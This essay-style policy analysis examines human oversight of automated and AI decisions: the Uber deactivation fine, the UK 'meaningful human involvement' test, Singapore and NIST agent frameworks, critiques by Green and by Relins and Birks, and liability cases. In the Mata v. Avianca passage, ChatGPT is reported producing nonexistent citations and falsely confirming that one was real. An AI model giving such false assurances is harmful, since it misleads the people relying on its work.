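The penalties can be large. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 and the duty to inform people as the legal grounds. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171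 French drivers. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no person had reviewed the deactivations, so the case does not settle how much review would have been enough. The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22, but a draft compromise among the member states left them out, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights group EDRi.

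### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new Articles 22A to 22D, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent law for the police and other law enforcement bodies, now uses the same definition.

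The EU and UK differ more in how they treat solely automated decisions than in how they define them. The EU prohibits such decisions when they have significant effects, unless an exception applies. The UK generally lets companies make them if the people affected are told and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

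In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the UK regulator, the ICO, says human involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it is applied and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the system's result does not meet this test.

In one ICO case study, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. In the same process, the manager may have properly made the decisions about green candidates.

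Suppose 350 of 500 applicants are red. Giving each of them four minutes of real attention would take about 23 hours, probably the time the employer bought the tool to save. The employer can either spend those hours or treat the rejections as automated and provide the safeguards. It cannot satisfy the test by pointing to the people who designed the scoring, because they did their work before anyone applied.

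Most employers in the ICO's study thought they were using automation only to support human decisions, but the evidence indicated that many decisions were solely automated. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The UK's guidance on AI and automated decisions is unfinished. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft from March, meant to inform a later statutory code. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

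The UK test covers the reviewer's position and conduct, not their results. A hiring manager with full authority who spends ten minutes on each application passes it even if they miss half of the tool's mistakes, as reviewers did in several of the experiments described earlier. The test is still a useful minimum, because a reviewer without the power to overrule the tool cannot stop any of its errors.

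### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework for agentic AI and the US *AI Risk Management Framework* are both voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the US framework in January 2023, before agents were in wide use.

IMDA's framework is more specific about when an agent should pause. It calls for a person to approve actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and suggests further checkpoints for unusual behaviour. It also recommends that organisations train reviewers and regularly audit whether their oversight still works.

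NIST asks organisations to specify who is responsible for oversight and to define, assess and document their oversight processes, but it does not list actions that need approval. A company whose agent pays invoices could follow NIST's framework, keep good records, and conclude that nobody needs to approve payments under $500. Under Singapore's guidance, the company would have to presume that a payment needs a checkpoint and justify exempting those under $500.

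| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Where a person has to decide | What has to be shown about the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted but not yet applicable | Before action on a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | That people can oversee the system effectively |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Before a significant decision, unless an exception applies | That it was more than a token |
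| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force | On request after most automated decisions | That it was meaningful, if the company says the decision was not automated |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Regular audits are recommended |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Wherever the organisation decides | An assessment of the process, with no set measure |

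International guidance is also moving toward human oversight. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists it as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with principles such as least privilege and interruptibility. They caution that the evidence for these principles varies considerably.

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does AI Augment Work?* that many such frameworks have rules on sign-off and audit trails that assume reviewers still have the skill to use them. A company could meet every requirement on the day it introduces an agent and have no competent reviewer left five years later, even if its procedure never changed.

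### Green's objection

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone because a caseworker is supposed to catch its mistakes. The vendor and the agency can then both blame the caseworker when the tool makes an error.

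Suppose a tool wrongly flags 400 of 10,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, and caseworkers, reviewing the flags under an oversight rule, catch half of these errors. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the rule spares 200 people. But if the rule made the tool acceptable, the other 200 lose their benefits because of a rule meant to protect them. Judging whether the public is worse off overall also requires knowing how many claims the caseworkers got wrong before they had the tool.

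So the strength of Green's objection depends on what would have happened without the rule, which is hard to observe and surely differs between agencies. His evidence on reviewers is easier to check. More recent experiments mostly support it, but they also show that people catch a substantial share of errors under good conditions.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it.

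### The argument from policing

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) raise a different objection about general-purpose AI in policing. They accept that review can work for a narrow tool. If software estimates that two faces match, an officer can add information the software lacks, such as that the suspect was in hospital that day, without having to redo the calculation.

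A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the officer's analytical work. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in the summary, the reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the summary was unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. On this view, an organisation saves work only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

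This argument is persuasive for omissions. If a summary of a 200-page file leaves out one neighbour's statement, the reviewer can only find the gap by reading the file. The argument is less persuasive for errors that someone can check against a source. If the summary gives the page number, a reviewer can confirm in a minute that a witness said the car was blue.

Checking a draft can also take almost as long as doing the work. Suppose an officer needs three hours to read the file and one to write the summary. Reading the file and correcting an AI draft might take three and a half hours, which saves half an hour while keeping full oversight. That is much less than the saving usually used to justify buying such a system. Nobody in the debate has measured these times for police work.

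Relins and Birks also don't think that limiting strict review to high-stakes uses would solve the problem. An incident summary looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. Any rule that places checks according to stakes has the same difficulty, because whoever sets the rule has to foresee how others will use the output.

They recommend narrow tools where available, a pause in police operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence on specific tasks, and an independent regulator. The pause is the most debatable recommendation, because some of the missing evidence can probably come only from supervised use. A trial in which officers also prepare the analysis without AI could supply that evidence, but it would take more time.

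### Replies to the critics

One reply is that the reviewer does not have to catch every error if the people affected can contest the result. They often know facts that the system and the reviewer lack. For example, a driver accused of fraud may be able to show that a road was closed and the detour was real. The GDPR and the UK rules both provide for contesting results.

But contesting a decision takes knowledge, time and some confidence. In an invented example, if 200 people wrongly lose their benefits, a quarter appeal and four in five appeals succeed, 40 people get their benefits back and 160 do not. Some loss at each stage is hard to avoid. People will rarely appeal errors in their favour. Benefits also stop until an appeal succeeds, so the appeal repairs harm that a checkpoint might have prevented.

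Another reply relies on the right to refuse. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case. This helps reviewers only if they can refuse in practice. A reviewer who has a quota of 80 files a day and a manager who asks about every override has the formal right but little freedom to use it. A broader version lets the affected person refuse automated treatment from the start. This is close to how European regulators read Article 22, which they treat as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

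Both leave most of the work to individuals. Green's proposal and the independent body that Relins and Birks want would move it to institutions that can demand evidence before a system is used. This seems the strongest of the replies, because the institution decides how many cases a reviewer gets, what they see and whether the tool is good enough to use. The approach is also slow, and an agency that writes its own justification may produce another document that nobody tests. Requiring results from tests with planted errors would make that harder.

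### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system, while the system's reputation stays intact. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received power, not its position. The operators made the accident worse and received much of the blame, although they were acting on what the panel showed.

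A reviewer at a checkpoint can easily be in this position. Suppose the purchasing manager approves a contract with the wrong payment term. The approval screen described the contract as "renewal on the agreed terms", and it was the manager's seventieth request that day. The log records the manager's name next to the approval, but not who chose the screen, the workload or the agent.

Wu and colleagues consider oversight meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to challenge the system. These conditions also provide a rough test of who is to blame for a missed error. If the supplier's email was on the screen and the manager approved the output after one second, despite having no other work waiting, the manager is largely responsible. If the email was not available, whoever designed the process bears most of the responsibility.

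### Who is liable to outsiders

An organisation usually cannot pass responsibility to its software when dealing with customers or courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports a similar position from the UK regulator, that companies stay responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

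For filings in US federal court, the law does give an individual the duty to check. The lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague had not read any of the cases, and the airline's lawyers could not find them. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The judge found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role", and fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly.

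The case became famous among lawyers, but the problem continued. In 2026, a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent US law firms, contained false citations generated by AI, despite the personal duty, the signature and the precedent already in place.

### Blame and prevention

A record of who signed off on a piece of work establishes who has to apologise, pay or explain if it is wrong. Holding that person responsible prevents the next error only if it changes what someone does beforehand. The threat of a fine might lead a lawyer with a free afternoon to look up every cited case, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per request doesn't have time for such checks and may reject more good work to be safe.

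A firm can catch most nonexistent citations by looking each one up in a legal database, which takes perhaps a minute. Suppose a firm's drafts contain 1,000 citations a month, ten of which do not exist, and the lawyers who sign catch half of those, so five reach the court. Looking up all 1,000 would take about 17 hours and would find nearly all ten. It would not catch real cases that contradict the brief's claims about them, so someone still has to read the important cases.

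The firm is better placed than the lawyer to introduce that step, which is a reason to hold it liable as well. US federal rules make a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. The same reasoning applies to the supplier contract. If the company bears the cost of a wrong payment term, it has a reason to add the supplier's email to the approval screen. It has less reason to change the screen for the next manager if it can hold the one who approved the contract responsible instead.
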